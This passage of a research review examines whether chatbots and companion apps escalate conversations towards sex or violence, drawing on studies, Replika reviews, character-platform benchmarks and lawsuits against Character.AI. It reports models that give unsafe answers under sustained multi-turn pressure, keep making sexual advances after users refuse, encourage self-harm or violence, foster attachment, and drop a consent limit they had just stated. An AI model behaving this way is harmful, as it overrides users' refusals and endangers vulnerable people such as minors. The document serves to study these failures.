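Elkins also warns that such results may depend on how researchers use a model. Many recent studies use an ordinary chat interface and a generic prompt. Elkins's early experiments, which used fine-tuning and direct access to the model's settings, produced surprising sexual jokes. Companion apps often add their own instructions and sometimes fine-tune the model, so calm stories from a standard chatbot are weak evidence about how an app's characters behave.

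Finished models can also write with more tension when asked, so their calmness is partly a default rather than a lack of ability. GPT-4's stories became about 40 per cent more suspenseful and engaging when Tian and colleagues had it plan the turning points. In *Spoiler Alert*, a writing process designed to increase tension closed roughly half the gap between model stories and *New Yorker* fiction.

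### Villains who shout

The study of villains that Rigby and colleagues cite measures how well models stay in character, so it is not further evidence of mildness. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested how well 18 leading models and variants played 800 fictional characters, from moral paragons to villains. Another language model deducted points whenever a performance was out of character. The average score fell from 3.21 for paragons to 2.62 for villains, with the largest drop between flawed but good characters (3.14) and selfish ones (2.71).

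Among villains, hypocrisy, deceit and selfishness were the hardest traits for the models to play. Some openly violent characters were easy, so the models did not lose points on villains for being too gentle. Francis Begbie, the brawler in *Trainspotting*, had an average penalty of 1.29, compared with 3.54 for deceitful villains in general. But other violent characters, such as Rat in *The Way of Shadows*, were among the hardest, so violence alone does not explain the scores.

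In one scene, a scheming queen tries to talk her way into a rival king's tower. In the original novel, she tries to seduce him. GLM-4.6, the best model at playing villains, wrote a tense battle of wits. Claude Opus 4.1 had the pair trade insults, then threats, and then had the king shove and grab her. This escalation is much like the one in the neighbours' quarrel over the hedge.

Yi and colleagues' scene shows that a model can play a villain badly by making him more aggressive than he should be. They chose the scene to illustrate a common failure and supplied two hostile characters and a tense setting, so it does not show how often a neutral scene turns violent. They suspect that safety training penalises deceptive language more heavily than ordinary aggression. If so, safety training could push some scenes towards open conflict, and the escalation would come from post-training as well as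 from fiction.

### Two models and no user

Conversations between models show what happens when no person pushes in any direction. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, usually with one assigned to support a proposal and the other to oppose it. They converted each reply into a list of numbers that represents its content and style, then calculated how far apart the two models finished:

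contraction = 1 − (distance when debating each other) / (distance when each debates a copy of itself).

Debating each other usually made the models more alike. Pairs moved 23.6 per cent closer on average, with results ranging from 68 per cent closer to slightly further apart.

The models sometimes became more alike without agreeing. Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to soften their positions, and some GPT models assigned to oppose a proposal came to support it. Grok stayed strongly supportive. When Ko and Geiping assigned no sides, the models settled at different opinions but did not become steadily more extreme. This counts against a general tendency to escalate, although a policy debate gives less reason to move towards a fight than a story does.

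Models can still push each other in a predictable direction. Anthropic reported in 2025 that more than 90 per cent of conversations between two copies of Claude Opus 4 moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbols with few words. One proposed explanation is that each copy answered the other's warmth with slightly more warmth. The same feedback could in theory intensify a quarrel in a role-play.

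### Long conversations with a user who pushes

Three studies from 2026 found that models behave worse under pressure over many turns, and in all three another language model played the user.

The earliest study, *The Slow Drift of Support* (Cheng, Kang and colleagues, January 2026), is about mental health. In it, GPT-5.2 played 50 patients in conversations of up to 20 turns with DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-3. The patients either followed a fixed plan of increasing pressure or adapted by pressing on weaknesses in each reply. The three models crossed a boundary in 87 per cent of conversations with the fixed plan and 88 per cent with the adaptive one, but they did so much sooner with the adaptive patients, after an average of 4.64 turns instead of 9.21.

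About half of these failures were promises of certainty, such as telling a patient that nothing could go wrong. The simulated patient drove the escalation in both versions, though in the adaptive one the patient could use the model's own concessions to push further. Cheng and colleagues ended each conversation at the first failure, so their results cannot show whether the models would have kept getting worse. They also had no comparison group of patients who did not push, so they could not measure how often the models would have failed without pressure.

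*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, September 2026) tested three open models, GPT-OSS-20B, Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 4 26B, on one request for specialised medical advice and one about weapons. One copy of a model played a user who persistently pursued the harmful request, and another copy played the assistant. The conversations continued even after an unsafe reply. A separate classifier judged 85 to 100 per cent of first replies safe, compared with 38 to 61 per cent of sixth replies and 15 to 44 per cent of fifty-first replies.

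The simulated user started this escalation, but may not have driven all of it. As the conversations went on, the classifier judged more of the user's messages safe, while the assistant's replies kept getting worse. Salmani and Lewis think that earlier demands and the assistant's own concessions may have influenced later replies. This resembles Wolf and colleagues' theory, in which each sentence of a conversation shifts what the model is likely to write next. The possible influence of earlier turns is also a reason not to treat turns as independent. However, a user can pursue the original request through messages that seem harmless by themselves, so the simulated user may have been pushing just as hard in milder words.

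The November study (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026, *CoMPASS*) has the best comparison group. It measures whether chatbots encourage parasocial attachment, here a user's one-sided emotional bond with a chatbot. Claude Sonnet 4 played four users in conversations of up to 12 turns with eight models. In some conversations, the users increasingly treated the chatbot as a person, expressed affection for it or depended on it, or did all three. In the control conversations, the same users did none of these things. Two language models scored every reply from 0 (keeping a boundary) to 3 (actively encouraging the attachment).

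According to the main judge, all the models except Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 (six of eight) encouraged attachment significantly more under all three kinds of pressure than in the control conversations. According to the second judge, only four models did. The judges ranked the models in almost the same order, so the ranking is more reliable than the size of the effects. In one longer, 36-turn trial, a Grok model ended up calling the user "my beloved" and pledging its devotion.

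Larger and smaller models from the same company had similar scores, but scores varied widely between companies. Singh and colleagues take this as evidence that post-training shapes the behaviour, though differences in the companies' pretraining data could also explain it. If they are right, post-training can limit gradual escalation, even though training a model to refuse harmful requests often fails to do so.

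The user drove the escalation here by design. The researchers instructed the model playing the user to keep escalating even when the chatbot resisted, and they excluded cases in which a chatbot introduces sexual or possessive content by itself.

### Which behaviour the studies measured

Researchers have tested models most thoroughly on fiction written on request. The tests cover GPT-4, OLMo, Qwen, Llama and Gemma, and the villain study adds most of the leading models of 2025. By default, finished models write with less tension or conflict than human authors, though some turn a subtle confrontation into a crude one. None of these studies measured sexual content or compared scenes that escalated to a given intensity with scenes that started there.

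The three studies of long conversations, which concern the assistant's own conduct, show that a persistent user can gradually lead many models into behaviour they avoid at first. They do not show that the models learned this from stories, because a model that tends to go along with the user would produce much the same results.

None of these studies measured whether a model steers a neutral scene towards sex or violence over many turns, which some users of companion apps complain about. The closest evidence of unprompted escalation is the 32 rises from safe prompts in gpt-4 and gpt-5.1, but these were single replies and mostly mild. For fiction, the closest evidence is the finished OLMo model, which on average took stories towards less conflict than their authors had. Neither result rules out escalation in a long role-play, and none of the studies tested the leading models of late 2026.

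Singh and colleagues plan a version of their test that gives the assistant an open turn and scores what it starts by itself. Running that version on fictional scenes, with a simulated user who never raises the stakes, would provide the missing measurement of whether a model escalates on its own.

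## What companion-app reports show and cannot show

Users of companion apps often report that a chatbot turned an ordinary conversation sexual or violent without being asked, a behavior that laboratory tests have mostly left out. Hundreds of separate complaints make it hard to doubt that this happens, but they are much weaker evidence of how often it happens or which part of a model's training is responsible.

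### What Replika users complained about

Many of the complaints concern Replika, an app that gives each user a single AI companion and had more than 10 million registered users by October 2024. Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025), in *AI-induced Sexual Harassment*, studied its reviews on the US Google Play store from September 2017 to October 2023. They began with 154,315 reviews in English, dropped 51,730 that were very short or too long, and used a program to keep only the 35,105 with a negative tone. They then used GPT-3.5 Turbo to pick out 1,040 that seemed to complain of sexual harassment. Human annotators rejected 240 of these as mistakes, leaving 800.

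The researchers sorted the 800 reviews by what they described. Some reviews fell into more than one category.

| What the review described | Reviews | Share of the 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual behaviour that persisted | 177 | 22.1% |
| Unwanted photos, or requests for photos | 106 | 13.2% |
| Sexual or romantic advances used to sell a subscription | 93 | 11.6% |
| Failure of a safety measure | 85 | 10.6% |
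| Sexual behaviour early in the conversation | 79 | 9.9% |
| Role-play that made the user uncomfortable | 23 | 2.9% |
| Too little detail to classify | 317 | 39.6% |

The study does not separately count users who said that Replika ignored a request to stop. Such reports appear in two categories, persistent behaviour and failed safety measures, which together contain 177 to 262 reviews (22 to 33 per cent of the total), depending on how much they overlap. The number of users who described an ignored request is probably lower, because both categories include other complaints. For example, some users had repeatedly downvoted the advances, and others received advances even though they had set their companion to be a friend or a brother.

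Few of the quoted reviews describe a scene that builds up. Some users reported sexual messages within minutes of starting, and one was offered a blurred sexual picture at the seventh message. A sales feature explains this case better than an escalation script, because the script would have had few earlier steps to build on and several users said that a blurred picture came with an offer of a paid subscription. However, the study excluded reviews longer than 68 tokens, so the remaining reviews had little room to describe a long conversation.

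### Complaints before and after changes to the app

Namvarpour and colleagues also compared the monthly share of complaints with changes to Replika. Complaints about sexual harassment began with the app's release in 2017, but Replika's developer did not start generating replies with GPT-2 until March 2020, so GPT-2's pretraining cannot explain the earliest complaints. The developer gained access to GPT-3 in June 2020 and stopped using it around January 2021. By August 2021 it was running its own version of GPT-2, fine-tuned on user feedback.

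Complaints increased after the move to generative models, but this does not show that pretraining caused the increase. The company probably began relying less on human-written replies at the same time, and the fine-tuning on user feedback came soon after. A much larger jump followed in September 2022, when Replika's avatars began sending selfies, some of them erotic. Complaints peaked at 2.97 per cent of reviews in December 2022. No change of base model is known to have caused that jump, so the selfies are the more likely cause.

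In early 2023, the company restricted erotic role-play after critical press coverage and an order from Italy's data protection authority. Complaints fell sharply. *The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (2024) reports that the company restored the feature for selected users about a month later. Its quick return suggests the restriction had suppressed the behaviour without erasing it, although the company could also have gone back to an older model.

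*The Dark Side of AI Companionship* draws on 35,390 conversation excerpts from screenshots that users posted to Replika's main forum on Reddit between 2017 and 2023. Researchers coded 2,000 excerpts by hand and used GPT-4o to code the rest. They found harmful behaviour by the chatbot in 29.3 per cent of the excerpts. Sexual misconduct made up 16.3 per cent of the harmful cases and physical aggression 8 per cent, and both often arose in role-play.

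Users had prompted some of the violence. In a popular challenge on the forum, they gave Replika an imaginary weapon to see what it would do, and some reported that it attacked animals or people in the story. A model that writes a shooting after a user hands its character a gun is following an obvious cue. Users seem less likely to have prompted the sexual content, because many said they had wanted only a friend and had clearly refused it.

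### Sixteen character platforms

Character.AI and similar platforms let users create characters and publish them for others to talk to. Wei, Zhang and Tyson (2026), in *Benchmarking and Understanding Safety Risks in AI Character Platforms*, tested 16 such platforms with 5,000 questions from SALAD-Bench, a public safety test covering 16 kinds of harm. On each platform they chose the 100 most popular characters and another 100 at random from the default listing. Each group answered all 5,000 questions, 50 per character.

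The researchers opened a new chat for each question. They asked it twice in a row, because some characters begin with a fixed reply, and combined the two answers. A separate model scored the result from 1 to 5, and a score of 3 or more counted as unsafe. The researchers did not count adult content as a failure if the character was allowed to produce it.

On average, the platforms gave unsafe answers to 65.1 per cent of the questions, compared with 17.7 per cent for ten general-purpose models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Even the safest platform gave unsafe answers to just under 39 per cent, a higher rate than any general-purpose model. Characters that were not supposed to produce adult content gave unsafe answers to 46 per cent of the questions about it.

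This is strong evidence that the platforms had weaker safeguards, but the reason is less clear. Many platforms fine-tune existing models for role-play and looser conversation, and Wei and colleagues suggest that this may have damaged the original safety training. Zhao and colleagues' experiment training models to play villains makes that plausible. But the platforms also differed from the general-purpose models in their instructions and often in their underlying models, and the general-purpose models had no character to play.

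Comparing characters within a platform is more informative because it removes much of the variation between companies. Cruel, vain and corrupt characters gave unsafe answers about 13 percentage points more often than their platform's average, while humble, optimistic and diplomatic ones did so about 10 points less often. Characters described as the user's enemy were 8 points above average, and friends were 4 points below. The written description therefore seems to matter, although creators of cruel characters may also write instructions that differ in other ways.

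Popular characters were less safe than randomly chosen ones on 13 of the 16 platforms, and the difference was statistically significant on eight. Wei and colleagues suggest that strict safeguards could make characters less appealing and so give companies less reason to add them. Users may also just like villains, in which case popularity would have no effect of its own.

The test did not measure escalation. Each chat contained only one question, many of the questions were direct requests for something harmful, and the researchers chose a deliberately difficult version of the test. A platform could fail most of these questions and still write a calm scene about two neighbours and their hedge. Wei and colleagues suggest studying longer conversations next.

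### Who begins the violence

Records of what people type show that violence is common in young people's use of chatbots. *How US Youth Use AI Chatbots* (Maheux, Boeldt and colleagues, 2026) analyses text that 3,363 Americans aged 17 or under typed into 88 AI apps between January and September 2025. The text came from a keyboard supplied with Aura, a parental monitoring app. Each of the 42,355 records contains everything that one user typed into one app on one day.

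Violence appeared in 6,460 of these records, or 15 per cent, and at least once for 21 per cent of the users. Records with violence contained the most words on average. Aura, which sells the app and employs several of the paper's authors, reports that companionship accounts for 42 per cent of children's AI use and that about 37 per cent of those interactions involve violence. Multiplying these figures puts violence in about 16 per cent of all use, close to the paper's result.

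But the keyboard recorded only the user's side. If a user wrote that her character had blocked the neighbour's punch, the record would count as violent whether she or the chatbot had started the fight. Maheux and colleagues suggest that some of the violent text may be a reaction to chatbots that began or escalated the violence. They also cite survey research in which a substantial minority of young users said that chatbots had pressured them or encouraged risky behaviour, often unprompted. But the keyboard records would look much the same if most users had started the fights themselves.

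The screenshot study usefully distinguishes harm that the chatbot began from harm that the user began. But users chose which part of a conversation to post, so the first hint of violence may have come before the screenshot.

Outside testers have usually brought up violence themselves. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, and CNN tested ten chatbots in late 2025, including Character.AI and Replika. According to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*, the testers posed as teenagers planning attacks in 18 scenarios, and eight of the ten chatbots were willing to help. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that Character.AI actively encouraged violence in seven cases, once suggesting that the user assault a politician.

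Encouragement goes further than agreeing to help, so some of those seven replies may have raised the severity of the conversation. But the testers had already described a violent plan, and Gizmodo cautioned that the findings seemed limited in scope and statistical rigour. The findings show that a companion app can fail to discourage violence, but not that it introduces violence into a peaceful scene.

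*No license required* (Consumer Federation of America, 2026) describes a smaller test with longer conversations. Companion characters at first discouraged a test user from abruptly stopping prescribed medication, but two later supported the user in coming off it. This resembles the weakening of safeguards that Salmani and Lewis measured over many turns, but it is not evidence of an escalation script because it involved advice rather than a story.

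### Lawsuits against Character.AI

The best-known reports come from lawsuits, where each side has a reason to present the conversations in a way that helps its case. In October 2024, a mother in Florida sued Character.AI, its founders and Google over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. She alleged that chatbots had groomed and sexually abused him and that the platform had caused his death, as recounted in *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt* (Harrison Dupré, 2026).

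Character.AI and Google settled that case in January 2026, according to the Reuters report *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges* (Horwitz, 2026). Character.AI settled several other suits over harm to teenagers the same year, according to *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). Because these cases settled, no trial tested the families' claims about what the chatbots did or why.

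Kentucky sued the company in the same month. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that chatbots exposed children to sexual role-play and encouraged violence and self-harm, and that the company put engagement ahead of children's wellbeing. For the claim about violence, it cites a 2025 risk assessment by Common Sense Media, a group that reviews media for families. The state blacked out many of its specific allegations, then filed an unredacted version in October 2026.

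The unredacted version quotes conversations from 2025 in which chatbots allegedly encouraged self-harm. It also quotes a user's email telling the company that a chatbot had become aggressive. The email could describe an escalation, but the published quotations do not show what the user and the chatbot had said before. Horwitz notes that the circumstances of the quoted chats are unclear.

Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, tried to reproduce the alleged behaviour and could not. Character.ai had added safeguards since 2025 and had restricted open-ended chats for users under 18 from November 2025. Even without those changes, one reporter's failed attempt would be weak evidence about rare behaviour.

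Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 (*Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*, 2026). The filing is not a finding that the allegations were true. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) names Smirks and Pangs Acquisition as the winning bidder for the platform, at over $32 million. The sale matters here mainly because it includes the AI models and adult users' chat histories, though not the accounts or data of users under 18. It still needed court approval, and a hearing was set for 7 and 8 December.

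### A performer's test of Muse

*No One Is Like This* (Cole, November 2026) describes how the adult performer Vanniall tested Muse, Meta's AI chatbot. She posed as a fan and asked Muse to play her at a convention, to see whether it would stop a fan who ignored boundaries, as a real fan had recently done to her.

Muse twice refused to play the real Vanniall as someone who would agree to anything sexual. It then created a fictional version indistinguishable from her and wrote an explicit role-play. Cole reports that it accepted and escalated every advance.

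Muse was allowed to have sexual conversations with adults, so the sexual content alone was not a failure. The more serious problem was dropping a limit it had just stated about a real person's consent. This fits shallow alignment, because safety training had affected Muse's first replies more than its later ones. But Vanniall steered the scene throughout, as her test required, so the case does not show what Muse would do with a user who wanted a friendly conversation at a convention.

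### Five explanations for the same complaint

Suppose a character in a companion app turns a quarrel about a hedge into a brawl, and the user complains. There are at least five possible explanations, and each leads to a different prediction.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What the reports show |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns from pretraining | The base model also escalates neutral scenes, especially after a gradual build-up | Few reviews describe a build-up, and Replika's earliest complaints predate GPT-2 |
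| Role-play fine-tuning | Escalation increases after this training, with the same base model and instructions | Character platforms are less safe than general-purpose models, but they differ in other ways too |
| Training for engagement | Escalation increases when the company rewards longer chats or higher ratings | Replika trained on user feedback, and popular characters are often less safe |
| The character description | The same model escalates as a bully but not as a friend | Cruel characters are less safe, but some Replika users chose a friend or a brother and still received advances |
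| The user's lead | Escalation follows hints from the user and stops when the user resists | Testers often led, but many Replika users said they had refused |

The reports count most clearly against the idea that companion apps escalate only because they follow the user's lead. A user who says no several times is not asking for more advances, and too many reviewers described roughly this situation for all of them to have misremembered it. Some may have left out earlier flirting, but that would not explain why the advances continued after the user refused.

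Pretraining could explain that persistence, and researchers could test this explanation. In some romance novels, a character refuses an advance shortly before a love scene, and a model that had learned this sequence might treat a user's refusal as part of the plot. If so, the base model should be more likely to produce further advances after a refusal than after an unrelated remark. A model that merely ignored refusals would produce them equally often in both cases. None of the companion-app studies made this comparison.

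A company can respond to engagement by training its model on ratings or the length of chats, or by adding features such as blurred pictures that lead to a payment page. The two are easy to confuse, and the Replika reviews are better evidence of the effect of features than of training. Namvarpour and colleagues cite research that Replika's main users are young men, a group more likely to begin offensive conversations with chatbots. A model trained on their ratings could learn to make advances that other users dislike. Some users found that their downvotes changed nothing, but this doesn't rule out training on ratings, because one person's votes would have little effect on a model trained on everyone's.

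These causes can also combine. A description that calls the neighbour hot-tempered leaves the model to fill in the rest from its training, perhaps from novels. Role-play fine-tuning may then make the model less likely to step out of character, and a sarcastic line from the user may start the quarrel. Removing any one of these factors could then prevent the brawl, so naming one as the sole cause would be misleading.

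### Why the complaints cannot give a rate

Nobody outside the companies knows how many conversations the complaints are drawn from. The 800 Replika reviews are about 0.8 per cent of those that passed the length filter, but this is a share of reviews, not of conversations or users. Most people never review an app, and upset users may be more likely to do so than mildly pleased ones. Namvarpour and colleagues acknowledge that complaints overrepresent bad experiences.

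The share of harmful screenshots could be misleading for the same reason. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 contains harmful behaviour, and users are 400 times as likely to post it as an ordinary one. About 29 per cent of posted conversations would then be harmful, almost exactly the share the Reddit study found. The result would be the same if 29 per cent of all conversations were harmful and users were equally likely to post either kind.

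The complaints can also undercount escalation. Users who enjoyed an unexpected sexual turn had no reason to complain, and others may have been too embarrassed to post. The complaints therefore set neither an upper nor a lower limit on how often chatbots escalate.

Much of this evidence also comes from old models. Replika's version of GPT-2 was far less capable than the models of late 2026. The tests of Character.AI and Muse are more recent, but the companies can change a model or its instructions without telling users. A complaint usually gives a date and the name of an app, which is not enough to identify the model, its training data or its instructions.

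### Records that would separate the explanations

The companies hold most of the evidence that outsiders lack. Four kinds of record would be especially useful:

- A random sample of complete conversations, including uneventful ones, with both sides of each exchange.
- The character description, hidden instructions and filter settings that applied to each conversation.
- Saved copies of the model after pretraining, after role-play fine-tuning and after any training on ratings or engagement.
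- The training texts and rewards used at each stage, and the dates when features such as selfies were introduced.

Complete conversations would show who raised the intensity first. Researchers could score each message on a scale from calm talk to a fight and count how often the chatbot raised the intensity when the user had not. They could then test for an escalation script by comparing scenes that built up to shouting with scenes that began with it, but this would not show where the model learned the script.

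To find out which stage of training caused the violence, researchers could give each saved model the same 1,000 neutral openings and have a scripted user stay calm throughout. Suppose the base model turned 40 of the scenes violent, the role-play model 45 and the version trained for engagement 160. The difference between 40 and 45 could easily be chance, so engagement training would be the likely cause of most of the violence. If the base model instead turned 150 scenes violent and later training barely changed the number, pretraining would be the better explanation. Repeating the test with a friendly description and a hostile one would measure how much the description adds.

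PIPPA, a public collection of Character.AI conversations from 2022 and 2023, contains both sides of each chat, so researchers could already count how often the user or the model escalated first. But volunteers contributed the chats, and the collection does not include the models that wrote the replies.

Character.AI's own archive is far larger. State attorneys general say it holds the chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts, including 2.1 million that belong to minors. Forty-two attorneys general tried to block its sale over privacy concerns, which also limit what researchers could reasonably ask for. The new owner could run the analysis itself and publish only the totals. Or it could let outside researchers test saved copies of the models with invented conversations, which would not require any user's private messages.
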